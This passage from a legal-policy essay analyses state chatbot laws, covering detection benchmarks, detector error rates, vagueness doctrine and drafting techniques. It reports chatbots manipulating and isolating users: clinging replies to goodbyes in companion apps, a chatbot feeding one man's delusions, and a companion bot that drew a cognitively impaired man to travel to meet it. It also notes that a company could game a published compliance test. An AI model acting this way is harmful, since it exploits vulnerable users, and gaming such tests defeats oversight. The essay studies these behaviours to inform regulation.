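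The researchers collected 65 cases in which courts had ruled on whether someone had crossed the line from giving legal information to practising law, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They turned the facts of each case into a user's story followed by three requests, and the judge's reasoning into a labelling rule for each request. One case concerned a company that had drafted a court document for an Ohio couple facing foreclosure. In the test, the user asks which documents to file. The reply counts as legal practice if it names the documents this user should file, and as information if it explains the usual options.

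Two of the researchers tried out the rules on sample conversations and discussed each disagreement. They then independently labelled 102 new replies and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. To label the rest, they compared two kinds of detector. A small model trained on 158 labelled replies reached a kappa of about 0.49 against the human labellers. A larger model, given the rule and the conversation in its instructions but no further training, reached 0.62 against one labeller and 0.59 against the other, so they used the larger model.

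The detector classed 58.4 per cent of 26,910 replies from 23 models as unauthorised practice. The rate ranged from 20.3 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and tended to be higher for newer models. It was 35.6 percentage points higher for Claude Fable 5 than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped from its constitution a principle against giving specific legal advice. The models differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that developers have considerable control over this behaviour.

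No court has ruled on any of these replies, and the researchers warn that judges might treat a chatbot differently from a human. OpenAI is making that argument in a lawsuit brought by the insurer Nippon Life, saying ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" who can practise law.

The method depended on 65 judicial decisions it could copy. The therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada could support a similar test, because courts and licensing boards have long decided what counts as treatment. Nobody could yet build one for "inappropriate emotional dependence", since no court has decided a case under that phrase. A company testing for it would have to write the labelling rules from its own reading of the statute.

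### Benchmarks of companion-like behaviour

A company can also start from a benchmark, a fixed set of test messages with a method for scoring the replies. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, INTIMA, from 53 Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with chatbots. They identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, grieving, or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages in the voice of users who behave in these ways. In one, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them.

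The INTIMA benchmark scores a reply for traits that encourage companionship, including excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation, and suggestions that the AI is better than people. It also scores traits that set boundaries, such as recommending human contact. All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. The rarest encouraging trait was suggesting that the AI is better than people.

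Some of these traits resemble the behaviours in New York's and Washington's laws, but a good score would not prove compliance. Kaffee and colleagues count a friendly follow-up question as an attempt to prolong the conversation, while Washington's item on discouraging breaks covers only statements designed for that purpose. The benchmark also tests one reply at a time, so it can't detect a chatbot that gradually draws a teenager away from her friends.

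The scoring also depends on a model's judgment, since Kaffee and colleagues used only Qwen-3 to label the replies. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the benchmark with three judges, who rated each reply low, medium or high. The judges each chose a different label in about 1.57 per cent of judgments. Random guessing would have produced a three-way split 22 per cent of the time, so they were clearly not guessing. But the 1.57 per cent figure leaves out cases in which two judges outvoted the third.

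Developers can improve quickly on a test they have defined. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on its emotional reliance test rose from 50.7 per cent in August 2025 to 97.6 per cent in October. The company built the test from cases its earlier models handled badly, so neither figure applies to ordinary conversations. Clinicians found a smaller improvement on difficult conversations, where the October model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. Although the two comparisons used different models and cases, a company should not assume that its automated score matches what an outside expert or a jury would conclude.

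### What a small error rate does to millions of conversations

A detector usually gives each reply a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more compliant replies (false positives).

Suppose the general assistant has 10 million conversations a day and three in every 10,000 contain a forbidden reply. The rate is illustrative, but its order of magnitude is plausible for a rare emotional behaviour, since OpenAI estimated that 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Suppose also that the detector catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations.

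| Product and threshold | Conversations | Violations | Violations caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, low threshold | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 99,970 | 2.6% |
| General assistant, high threshold | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 9,997 | 15% |
| AI friend, goodbyes only, low threshold | 10,000 | 3,700 | 3,330 | 63 | 98% |

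With the low threshold, the company would block 37 innocent conversations for every real violation. Many would be those most similar to violations, such as condolences or a kind word to an anxious student. The high threshold in the table reduces false positives to 0.1 per cent, but the detector misses 1,200 violations a day instead of 300. A company that fears penalties more than complaints about blocked replies will probably choose the low threshold.

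The AI friend's row uses the same detector at the low threshold, but assumes that 37 per cent of replies to goodbyes are manipulative, about the average that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. Because violations are so common, the detector is almost always right when it flags a reply. The same conduct clause is therefore much easier to enforce automatically against companion apps than against general assistants, which is a practical argument against very broad coverage definitions like New York's.

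False positives also distort a company's records. The low threshold would flag about 1 per cent of the assistant's conversations, which is about 34 times the true rate. An enforcer who obtained that figure might take it as evidence of widespread violations. The company could correct the figure by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations.

Instead of blocking a flagged reply, a company can have the model rewrite it. A false positive then delays the answer by a second and perhaps makes it slightly less warm. The company can also send doubtful cases to a larger model. Pitis and colleagues recommend using their detector for monitoring and escalation rather than as the sole means of enforcement. On real calls about insurance benefits, even its best version approved about 20 per cent of the violations, usually with high confidence, so escalating only the doubtful cases would have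 caught few of those it missed.

Detecting dependence in users is also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 signs of overreliance, but the researchers were unsure how well the result would generalise for signs that few users had shown.

### What low agreement shows about fair notice

A company challenging a definition that uses "excessive praise" could bring a study to court showing that trained labellers agree on what the phrase covers little more often than chance. The study would be relevant to both tests for vagueness, because if trained labellers can't apply the words consistently, an ordinary person may not understand them either, and two enforcers may reach different decisions about the same chatbot.

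But under *Williams*, a court deciding whether a law is vague asks whether it is clear what fact must be proved, not whether kappa reaches some minimum. A kappa of 0.3 does not show why the labellers disagreed. The labellers in the study by Pitis and colleagues disagreed because they lacked information, and most of the problem disappeared when they received it. In law, that kind of disagreement is a hard question of fact. Juries often disagree about whether a driver was careless, but that does not make the law of negligence void. The psychiatrists disagreed because they had different ideas of a good reply, which more information about the transcript would not have settled. Their disagreement is closer to the fault in *Coates*, where the ordinance set no standard. A challenger would therefore benefit from asking labellers why they disagreed, as well as measuring how often they did.

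High agreement among a company's labellers can mislead, because it reflects how clear the company's own labelling rule is, not how clear the statute is. Two tutoring companies could write contradictory rules for "excessive praise" and each reach a kappa of 0.8 among its own staff. A company that needed ten pages of its own instructions to reach that figure would have evidence that the statute gave it little guidance. A fairer test would give several groups only the statute's text, have each group write its own labelling rule, and compare how they label the same examples.

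Labelled transcripts may be more useful in an overbreadth challenge. A company that had labelled a random sample of its replies could show a judge what share of those covered by a ban were harmless. NetChoice lacked this kind of evidence in California and Ohio. A facial challenge would also need similar samples from other kinds of product.

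## Drafting techniques that courts and developers can apply

A company can test its chatbot only against what the statute describes, so the drafter's choices determine much of what the engineers can do later. Legislators have about a dozen ways to make a definition clearer, and nearly all involve tradeoffs. In Hawaii in 2026, for example, the state attorney general's lawyers marked up chatbot bills for vagueness, while Google, a trade association and a small local software firm asked for changes of their own.

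### Defining the loaded word

A legislature can keep a loaded word as a label if the definition doesn't depend on the word's ordinary meaning. California's "addictive feed" survived a vagueness challenge because the definition referred to a feed's use of information about the viewer, not to addiction. A drafter can test a definition by deleting the label and seeing whether a company could still comply.

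Hawaii's SB 3001 originally required reasonable measures against statements that "sexually objectify" a minor, but did not define the phrase. The attorney general's department suggested defining it as making sexual comments about the user's body or appearance, which anyone can look for in a transcript. The suggestion appears in the committee papers of 10 February 2026, which open with the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

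The lawyers did less well with "emotional dependency". Hawaii's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (April 2026) proposed defining it as a pattern in which a minor develops "an excessive emotional reliance" on the service. This is circular, because reliance is another word for dependency, and "excessive" raises the same doubt as Washington's clause on praise. The department's definition of "emotional attachment", a "sustained bond that develops through repeated interaction", avoids this circularity but would cover a child's fondness for a spelling app.

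Defining a vague term can also move the vagueness into the definition. Hawaii's HB 1782 defined "material risk of harm", but the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General warned that providers might not be able to tell from the definition which systems they had to keep from minors.

The drawback of a clear-cut definition is that it rarely matches its label. SB 976's definition of "addictive feed" does not cover a feed that plays the same videos to everyone, one after another, though such a feed may hold a child's attention just as long as a personalised one.

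### Observable features in place of effects

If a rule covers what a product does, no one has to determine how a user felt. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, draws a similar lesson from the two California rulings. Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Design Code, advises legislators to define covered businesses by their audience or design features rather than their content.

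Chatbot bills mostly regulate words, but words can be observable too. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263*, as introduced, listed "an explicit claim" that the service is human or artificially sentient, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor. The word "explicit" makes the first item easier to apply, but it excludes implied claims, such as a bot saying it grew up in Ohio. The same list included a statement that "simulates a romantic or sexual innuendo". This is harder to apply because an innuendo is already indirect, and it is hard to tell what simulating one would mean.

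Hawaii's lawyers objected to almost the same phrase in SB 3001, and to the phrase "simulate emotional dependence", which Oregon has enacted. They thought it unclear which statements these phrases covered and feared arbitrary enforcement. They also objected that a ban on particular statements is content-based, a problem that better wording would not fix. They advised replacing the whole subsection with reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from passing as human when a user is seeking help over suicide or self-harm.

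Identifying the forbidden words exactly makes a clause less vague, but it also makes the clause more plainly a regulation of content, which is harder to defend constitutionally. A rule about product design, such as a limit on unprompted messages at night, is easier to defend on both grounds but addresses the harm less directly.

### Elements that must all be present

One draft of Georgia's companion law, *S. B. 540 (SUB)*, covered any chatbot "capable of sustaining a relationship or simulated companionship" across several interactions. Another draft, *S. B. 540*, instead covered systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by doing certain listed things, and the enacted definition has the same form.

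When a definition joins several imprecise criteria with "and", a company can conclude that its product is not covered as soon as it is sure that one of them is missing. A tutoring company, for example, may not know whether remembering a pupil's mistakes counts as a relationship, but if the definition also requires unprompted questions about feelings and its app never asks them, the app is not covered.

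However, a companion can also escape the definition by dropping one element. A legislature could require any two of the three instead. An AI friend that stopped asking unprompted questions would then still be covered because of its memory and personal conversations, but so would the general assistant, which has the same two features. Counting elements cannot separate two products that do the same things, so a drafter who wants to treat them differently has to rely on how their makers design or market them.

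### Closed lists

A list that follows "means" is complete, unlike one that follows "including". SB 3001 had two overlapping clauses on manipulation. One forbade manipulative techniques "intended to foster emotional dependency" and gave no examples. The other gave examples, such as techniques that create "artificial rewards, simulated exclusivity, or pressure to continue interacting". Hawaii's lawyers recommended keeping only the clause with examples because it was more specific. The examples help, but because they follow "including", an operator still could not treat them as the whole prohibition.

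Closing the list would cure that problem, but the law would always lag behind the industry. For example, neither Washington's nor Oregon's item on goodbyes covers the curiosity hook. A compromise is a closed list that a regulator may add to after giving notice. Each new tactic would then be lawful until the rule against it took effect, which might take a year.

### Knowledge of a definite fact

The "reason to know" requirement did not make the Design Code definite enough because it applied to whether a business would materially harm a particular child. A scienter requirement works better when it concerns a user's age or whether a chatbot writes a certain kind of sentence. Drafters can make it more definite still by specifying what gives a company that knowledge, such as its own tests showing the behaviour or a user sending it a transcript.

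Hawaii's SB 3001 barred operators from "knowingly or intentionally" causing a service to represent that it provides professional mental health care. The state's Office of Consumer Protection asked the committee to remove those words, because Hawaii's general law on unfair and deceptive practices requires no proof of intent and the extra burden would make enforcement harder. The office had a good case on this clause, since a claim to provide therapy is definite enough without a scienter requirement. Removing that requirement matters more where a model might write the forbidden sentence by chance. In that situation, a duty to take reasonable measures protects a careful company without requiring the state to prove what anyone knew.

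### The typical user

The House version of SB 3001, published as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires a notice if "a reasonable person" would be led to believe that the chatbot is human. This test has one answer for each product, regardless of who is using it. Tennessee's original bill instead covered AI so lifelike that "an individual would feel" able to befriend it. On a literal reading, it could cover a product because the most susceptible person in the state would feel that way.

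A test based on the typical user leaves out the people most at risk. Thongbue Wongbandue, who was cognitively impaired, travelled to meet Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie, which a reasonable person would probably not have done. Federal consumer law partly addresses this problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, judges a practice aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An app marketed to 13-year-olds would be judged by how a reasonable 13-year-old would understand it. This would not have helped Wongbandue, because Meta did not aim the chatbot at people with cognitive impairments.

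### Borrowed legal terms

A settled term keeps its meaning only if the new law uses it in the same way. The drafter should check who has been applying the term, at what point, and to whom. "Best interests" failed in the Design Code because its meaning came from family cases about one child at a time. Johnson adds that the United Nations has explained what the phrase means for digital services, but that this does not give it a clear meaning in American law because the United States has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

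Nevada's therapy law borrows existing terms more safely. The state's licensing statutes already set out which services need a licence, so people can check before they open a practice, and the AI provision uses those statutes for the same purpose. Tennessee's SB 1580 similarly relies on the state's existing list of mental health professionals. Healthcare Law Insights calls SB 1580 "more measured" than SB 1493 because it concentrates on harmful conduct that is easy to define. However, a borrowed term keeps any gaps it had in the original law. For example, a companion app that calls itself a grief guide or a life coach is not claiming a licensed title.

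### Carve-outs by function

A statute that defines its coverage broadly needs exclusions. In comments on Hawaii's HB 1782, CCIA (2026), the trade association that sued Texas over H.B. 18, objected to covering any public AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation". It thought the phrase could cover customer service bots, productivity tools with a chat window, and wellness apps that respond to questions about a user's goals.

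A Georgia bill with the same test dealt with this by listing functions. According to the Georgia General Assembly, it excluded systems designed for "a narrow and discrete topic" and those designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers, or mainly for businesses. The strength of this technique is that a company knows its product's purpose and intended market before launch.

Each exclusion is itself a definition that can be vague. If a law excludes products limited to a narrow topic, for example, algebra would qualify, but homework might not. Exclusions can matter more than the definition they qualify, as the title of Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, suggests. An exclusion can also exempt the products that caused the concern.

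### Numbers

A numeric requirement such as "every three hours" is clear but somewhat arbitrary, and companies may design around it. Google asked Hawaii to require reminders every three hours instead of hourly, to match California and New York and avoid what it called an unworkable patchwork of state laws. Google offered no evidence about how often a child needs reminding, and legislators who choose an hour seldom have any either.

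Numbers could also make "reasonable measures" testable. For example, a rule could treat an app as compliant if it produces no clinging reply in 300 randomly chosen test goodbyes. An app with a true rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.99^300), so a pass is good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The rule would have to make the company report every run, because an app with a 1 per cent rate would have about a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

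### Leaving details to a regulator

SB 976 left it to California's attorney general to decide how companies should check ages, with rules due before 1 January 2027. The Ninth Circuit refused to judge the age checks before then because it could not tell how much speech would be burdened by rules that had not been written. Delegation can thus postpone a lawsuit as well as supply detail. The Supreme Court also noted in *Hoffman Estates* that administrative rules could narrow a potentially vague law.

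The duty to treat users as minors unless the company has reasonably determined otherwise begins on the regulator's deadline for issuing the rules, so the statute guarantees companies almost no time to adapt. A better clause would start the duty a fixed period after the regulator publishes its rules.

Regulators also need expertise. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator because its staff would need help understanding how the companies' systems work. If a legislature leaves difficult definitions to a regulator without funding that expertise, the resulting rules may be no clearer than the statute.

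### Safe harbours

The Reason Foundation proposed adding an affirmative defence, which the operator must prove, to Washington's companion law. An operator would qualify if it took reasonable steps to disclose clearly that the service is AI, adopt a protocol to stop the service from claiming to be human, and adopt a protocol that refers suicidal users to crisis services. The foundation argued that this would reduce overcautious compliance while encouraging companies to invest in the safeguards that legislators wanted.

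The proposal's three steps largely repeat duties that the act already states clearly, which is where companies least need protection. An operator that qualified for the defence would therefore have broken few of the other rules. Reason excluded the manipulation clauses, which contain the phrase "excessive praise" and are where a company would most want to know how to comply. An operator could also satisfy the steps on paper, because it can "adopt" a protocol that does not work.

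A safe harbour would do more if it applied to the unclear clause and required results. That would suit small operators. Aidgentic, a firm that builds business tools on models licensed from larger companies, told Hawaii's senators that it had no technical way to guarantee what those models would write. It compared the bill to holding a website builder liable for a flaw in the browser. The comparison overstates what the bill required, which was mostly reasonable measures or protocols, but with a list of sufficient steps, Aidgentic would have known how to comply.

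Another type of safe harbour gives a company time to fix a violation. The Design Code offered 90 days after written notice from the attorney general. This protects companies from penalties for honest misreadings of a vague rule, but it also lets them do nothing to comply until they receive notice.

### Severability

A severability clause directs a court to keep the rest of a law if part of it is held invalid. California's SB 976 had one, and the Ninth Circuit removed the rule on like counts and left the rest in place. California courts also require that the invalid part be grammatically and functionally separable, and that the legislature would have passed the law without it.

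The Design Code had no such clause, and its drafters had tied the 90-day period for fixing violations to a requirement that businesses write reports on risks to children. When the courts blocked that requirement on free speech grounds, the 90-day period was blocked too. The trial judge concluded that the whole Code should be struck down, because the legislature had passed it only after adding that period. In March 2026, more than three years after NetChoice sued, the Ninth Circuit sent back the question of whether the otherwise valid provisions could stand without it. The court noted that legislators had changed other provisions at the same time as they added the 90 days.

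Drafters can keep one invalid prohibition from invalidating the rest of a law by giving each prohibition its own paragraph, without cross-references, and by adding a severability clause. However, such a clause makes it easier for legislators to vote for provisions that may be unconstitutional. Severing a provision can also leave a law that nobody proposed. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found that an exception to the federal ban on robocalls favoured one kind of speech, so it struck out the exception and kept the ban. If a court did the same to a chatbot law's exemption for video games, the law would become broader.

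### The case against precision

A precise rule shows a dishonest company exactly how far it can go. If the law forbids a chatbot to say it will be lonely, the company can train it to say it has a secret to share instead. Legislatures have therefore long used general standards against dishonest trade. Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices since 1938, and the states have similar laws. Neither word describes a particular act, and the ban has covered methods of cheating invented after Congress passed it.

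Such standards can survive the objection that they give too little notice of what the law requires. After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, the FTC sued, calling the company's poor security unfair. Wyndham answered that the FTC had never said what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that defence, reasoning that Wyndham needed only fair notice that a court could find its conduct unlawful, and that it certainly had such notice after the second break-in. An operator that had received many complaints about its chatbot would be in a similar position.

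Plaintiffs are also winning cases against technology companies under general legal standards. Johnson reports that on 24 March 2026 New Mexico's attorney general won a case against Meta for misleading consumers about the safety of its products, and that the next day a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the claims that plaintiffs bring against chatbot makers: defective design, failure to warn, negligence, and deceptive or unfair trade practices. None of these claims requires a statutory definition of companionship or dependence.

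"Unfair" is acceptable where "materially detrimental" was not partly because federal law narrows its meaning. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and companies can consult decades of decisions applying that test. The consequences of a breach also differ. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general standard, so the company usually receives an order before it faces a penalty. The Design Code imposed a penalty for every child affected, under a standard with no past decisions to interpret it. However, many state consumer laws allow penalties for a first breach, and some let individuals sue.

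Regulating chatbots also differs from regulating computer security because a chatbot's replies may be protected speech, and courts demand more exact notice from laws that restrict such speech. A general standard is safest when applied to a company's claims about its product, because states may forbid misleading advertising, and riskiest when applied to the chatbot's conversations.

A legislature could combine a specific list with a general standard. It could impose immediate penalties for a few listed tactics, and let the attorney general seek an order against any other tactic that causes substantial injury, with penalties only if the company continues. A company that invented a new form of emotional pressure could then be ordered to stop, but would not immediately owe penalties for misjudging a borderline message.

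### Google's amendments in Hawaii

Companies also ask for precise wording, and the wording they propose may determine whether a law covers them. Google testified in favour of SB 3001 in February 2026 but asked the senators to drop a provision that it said would let individuals sue, and to apply the law only to account holders, not guests. It also asked them to change the definition of a conversational AI service, which expressly covered systems built into other platforms and applications.

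Google justified the last change by saying the bill would cover things nobody thinks of as chatbots. For example, Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places to visit, and people can ask Gemini, Google's AI model, to summarise a document in Google Docs. Google said it had already built safeguards into Gemini for users under 18, including measures against simulated relationships, and that it wanted a minimum standard for the whole industry.

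An exemption based on where a chatbot is housed reasonably spares a map app from needing a suicide protocol, but it would also exempt a companion chatbot inside a messaging app or social network. Transformer reports that Google voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, all of which had such an exemption in March. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the wording or any role it had in shaping the bills. The Chamber of Progress told Transformer that it had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a stricter law in Hawaii, feared that legislators would think they had solved the problem when children still lacked protection. By September NPR had found that some of the year's new laws exempted most of the popular chatbots.

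The words "primarily simulates human conversation" can have the same effect if a court reads them as a test of purpose, because the maker of a general assistant can say that people use it mainly to write, search and code. CCIA fears that the phrase covers too much. If a phrase can be read as narrowly as critics fear and as broadly as industry fears, the legislature has left the main decision to a court.

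A Colorado Senate committee drafted a better exemption in an amendment published by the Colorado General Assembly. The exemption depends on what a built-in feature is designed to do as well as where it is housed, and it excludes features of social media platforms. If a court ignored the amendment's circular condition, Gemini in a document would qualify, but a chatbot inside Instagram would not.

### Redrafting "provide emotional support"

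These techniques can fix some of the problems in Tennessee's SB 1493, but not all of them. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) made it a felony to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support" but did not define the phrase. Paul Hebert testified about a narrower harm, in which a chatbot fed his delusions and steered him away from other people.

The redraft can start by moving the duty from whoever trains a model to whoever offers the chatbot and replacing prison with a civil penalty.

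> An operator shall not offer the public a chatbot that provides emotional support. The civil penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation.

This version covers a start-up that licenses a finished model and instructs it to be a devoted friend. The original may have missed that case. It no longer covers a developer that only supplies models. The vagueness objection remains because "emotional support" could still mean a kind of reply or an effect on the user, and the overbreadth objection remains because the clause still forbids Maya to console a widow. The lighter penalty helps against a vagueness challenge only if the court does not treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech.

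A definition settles the ambiguity.

> "Emotional support" means a reply that expresses sympathy, reassurance or encouragement to a user who has said that they are in distress.

Labellers could now apply the clause to a transcript. It covers Maya's condolences, the assistant's advice about exam nerves, and a calm reply to someone considering suicide. It does not cover the nightly conversations about football with a lonely man who never mentions his feelings. The vagueness objection has mostly gone, but the overbreadth objection is stronger, because nobody can now argue that the law means something milder than a ban on comfort. Further work on the definition would not help, so the drafter has to forbid something else.

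> When a user has said that they are in distress, an operator's chatbot shall not (a) tell the user to seek help from nobody else; (b) say that it understands or cares for the user better than people do; or (c) after the user has said goodbye, ask the user to stay or express distress.

The clause no longer uses the term "emotional support." It allows condolences and crisis advice, and it forbids the isolation that Hebert described. Paragraph (a) also avoids a fault in Washington's rule on secrecy, because it lets a chatbot advise an abused girl not to confide in her father as long as it does not tell her to confide in nobody. The law could apply to every public chatbot without a list of exemptions, because Google Maps and the algebra tutor have no reason to say any of the forbidden things. It does not cover the curiosity hook, the reply that encourages a delusion, or a slow withdrawal from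 friends in which the chatbot never says a forbidden sentence. Three objections remain: a single stray reply breaks the law, the rule applies to fiction and to consenting adults' conversations with chatbots, and it restricts speech by its content.

Two of those objections call for a narrower duty.

> An operator that knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18 must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from making these statements to that user. This section does not apply to a character's lines in a story the user has chosen, unless the user is speaking about their own distress.

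The clause now covers an AI friend that tells a 14-year-old it is the only one who cares. It does not cover Hebert, who is an adult, or children whom the operator has no reason to suspect are minors. It allows an innkeeper in a game to beg the hero not to leave, though some cases will be hard when a player's own troubles enter the story. The operator's remaining complaint about notice is that it cannot tell which measures are reasonable.

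> An operator has taken reasonable measures if, in the past six months, it ran the attorney general's published test of 300 conversations, found none of these statements, reported every run, and corrected any fault that users have since reported. The attorney general may add statements to the list by rule, with six months' notice. If a court holds one paragraph of the list invalid, the others remain in force.

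A company whose chatbot makes forbidden statements in 3 per cent of relevant conversations would have roughly one chance in 10,000 of passing the test. But a chatbot that makes them once in 1,000 conversations would pass about three times in four, and with 50,000 relevant conversations a day it would send about 50 forbidden replies. A company could also train its model on the published test and neglect everything else, so the attorney general would have to keep changing the conversations.

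The content objection applies to every version. If a court treats the replies as protected speech, Tennessee would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, with evidence that these statements harm minors and that a warning or parental controls would not protect them as well. The goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would be only weak evidence of harm to minors, because the participants were adults.
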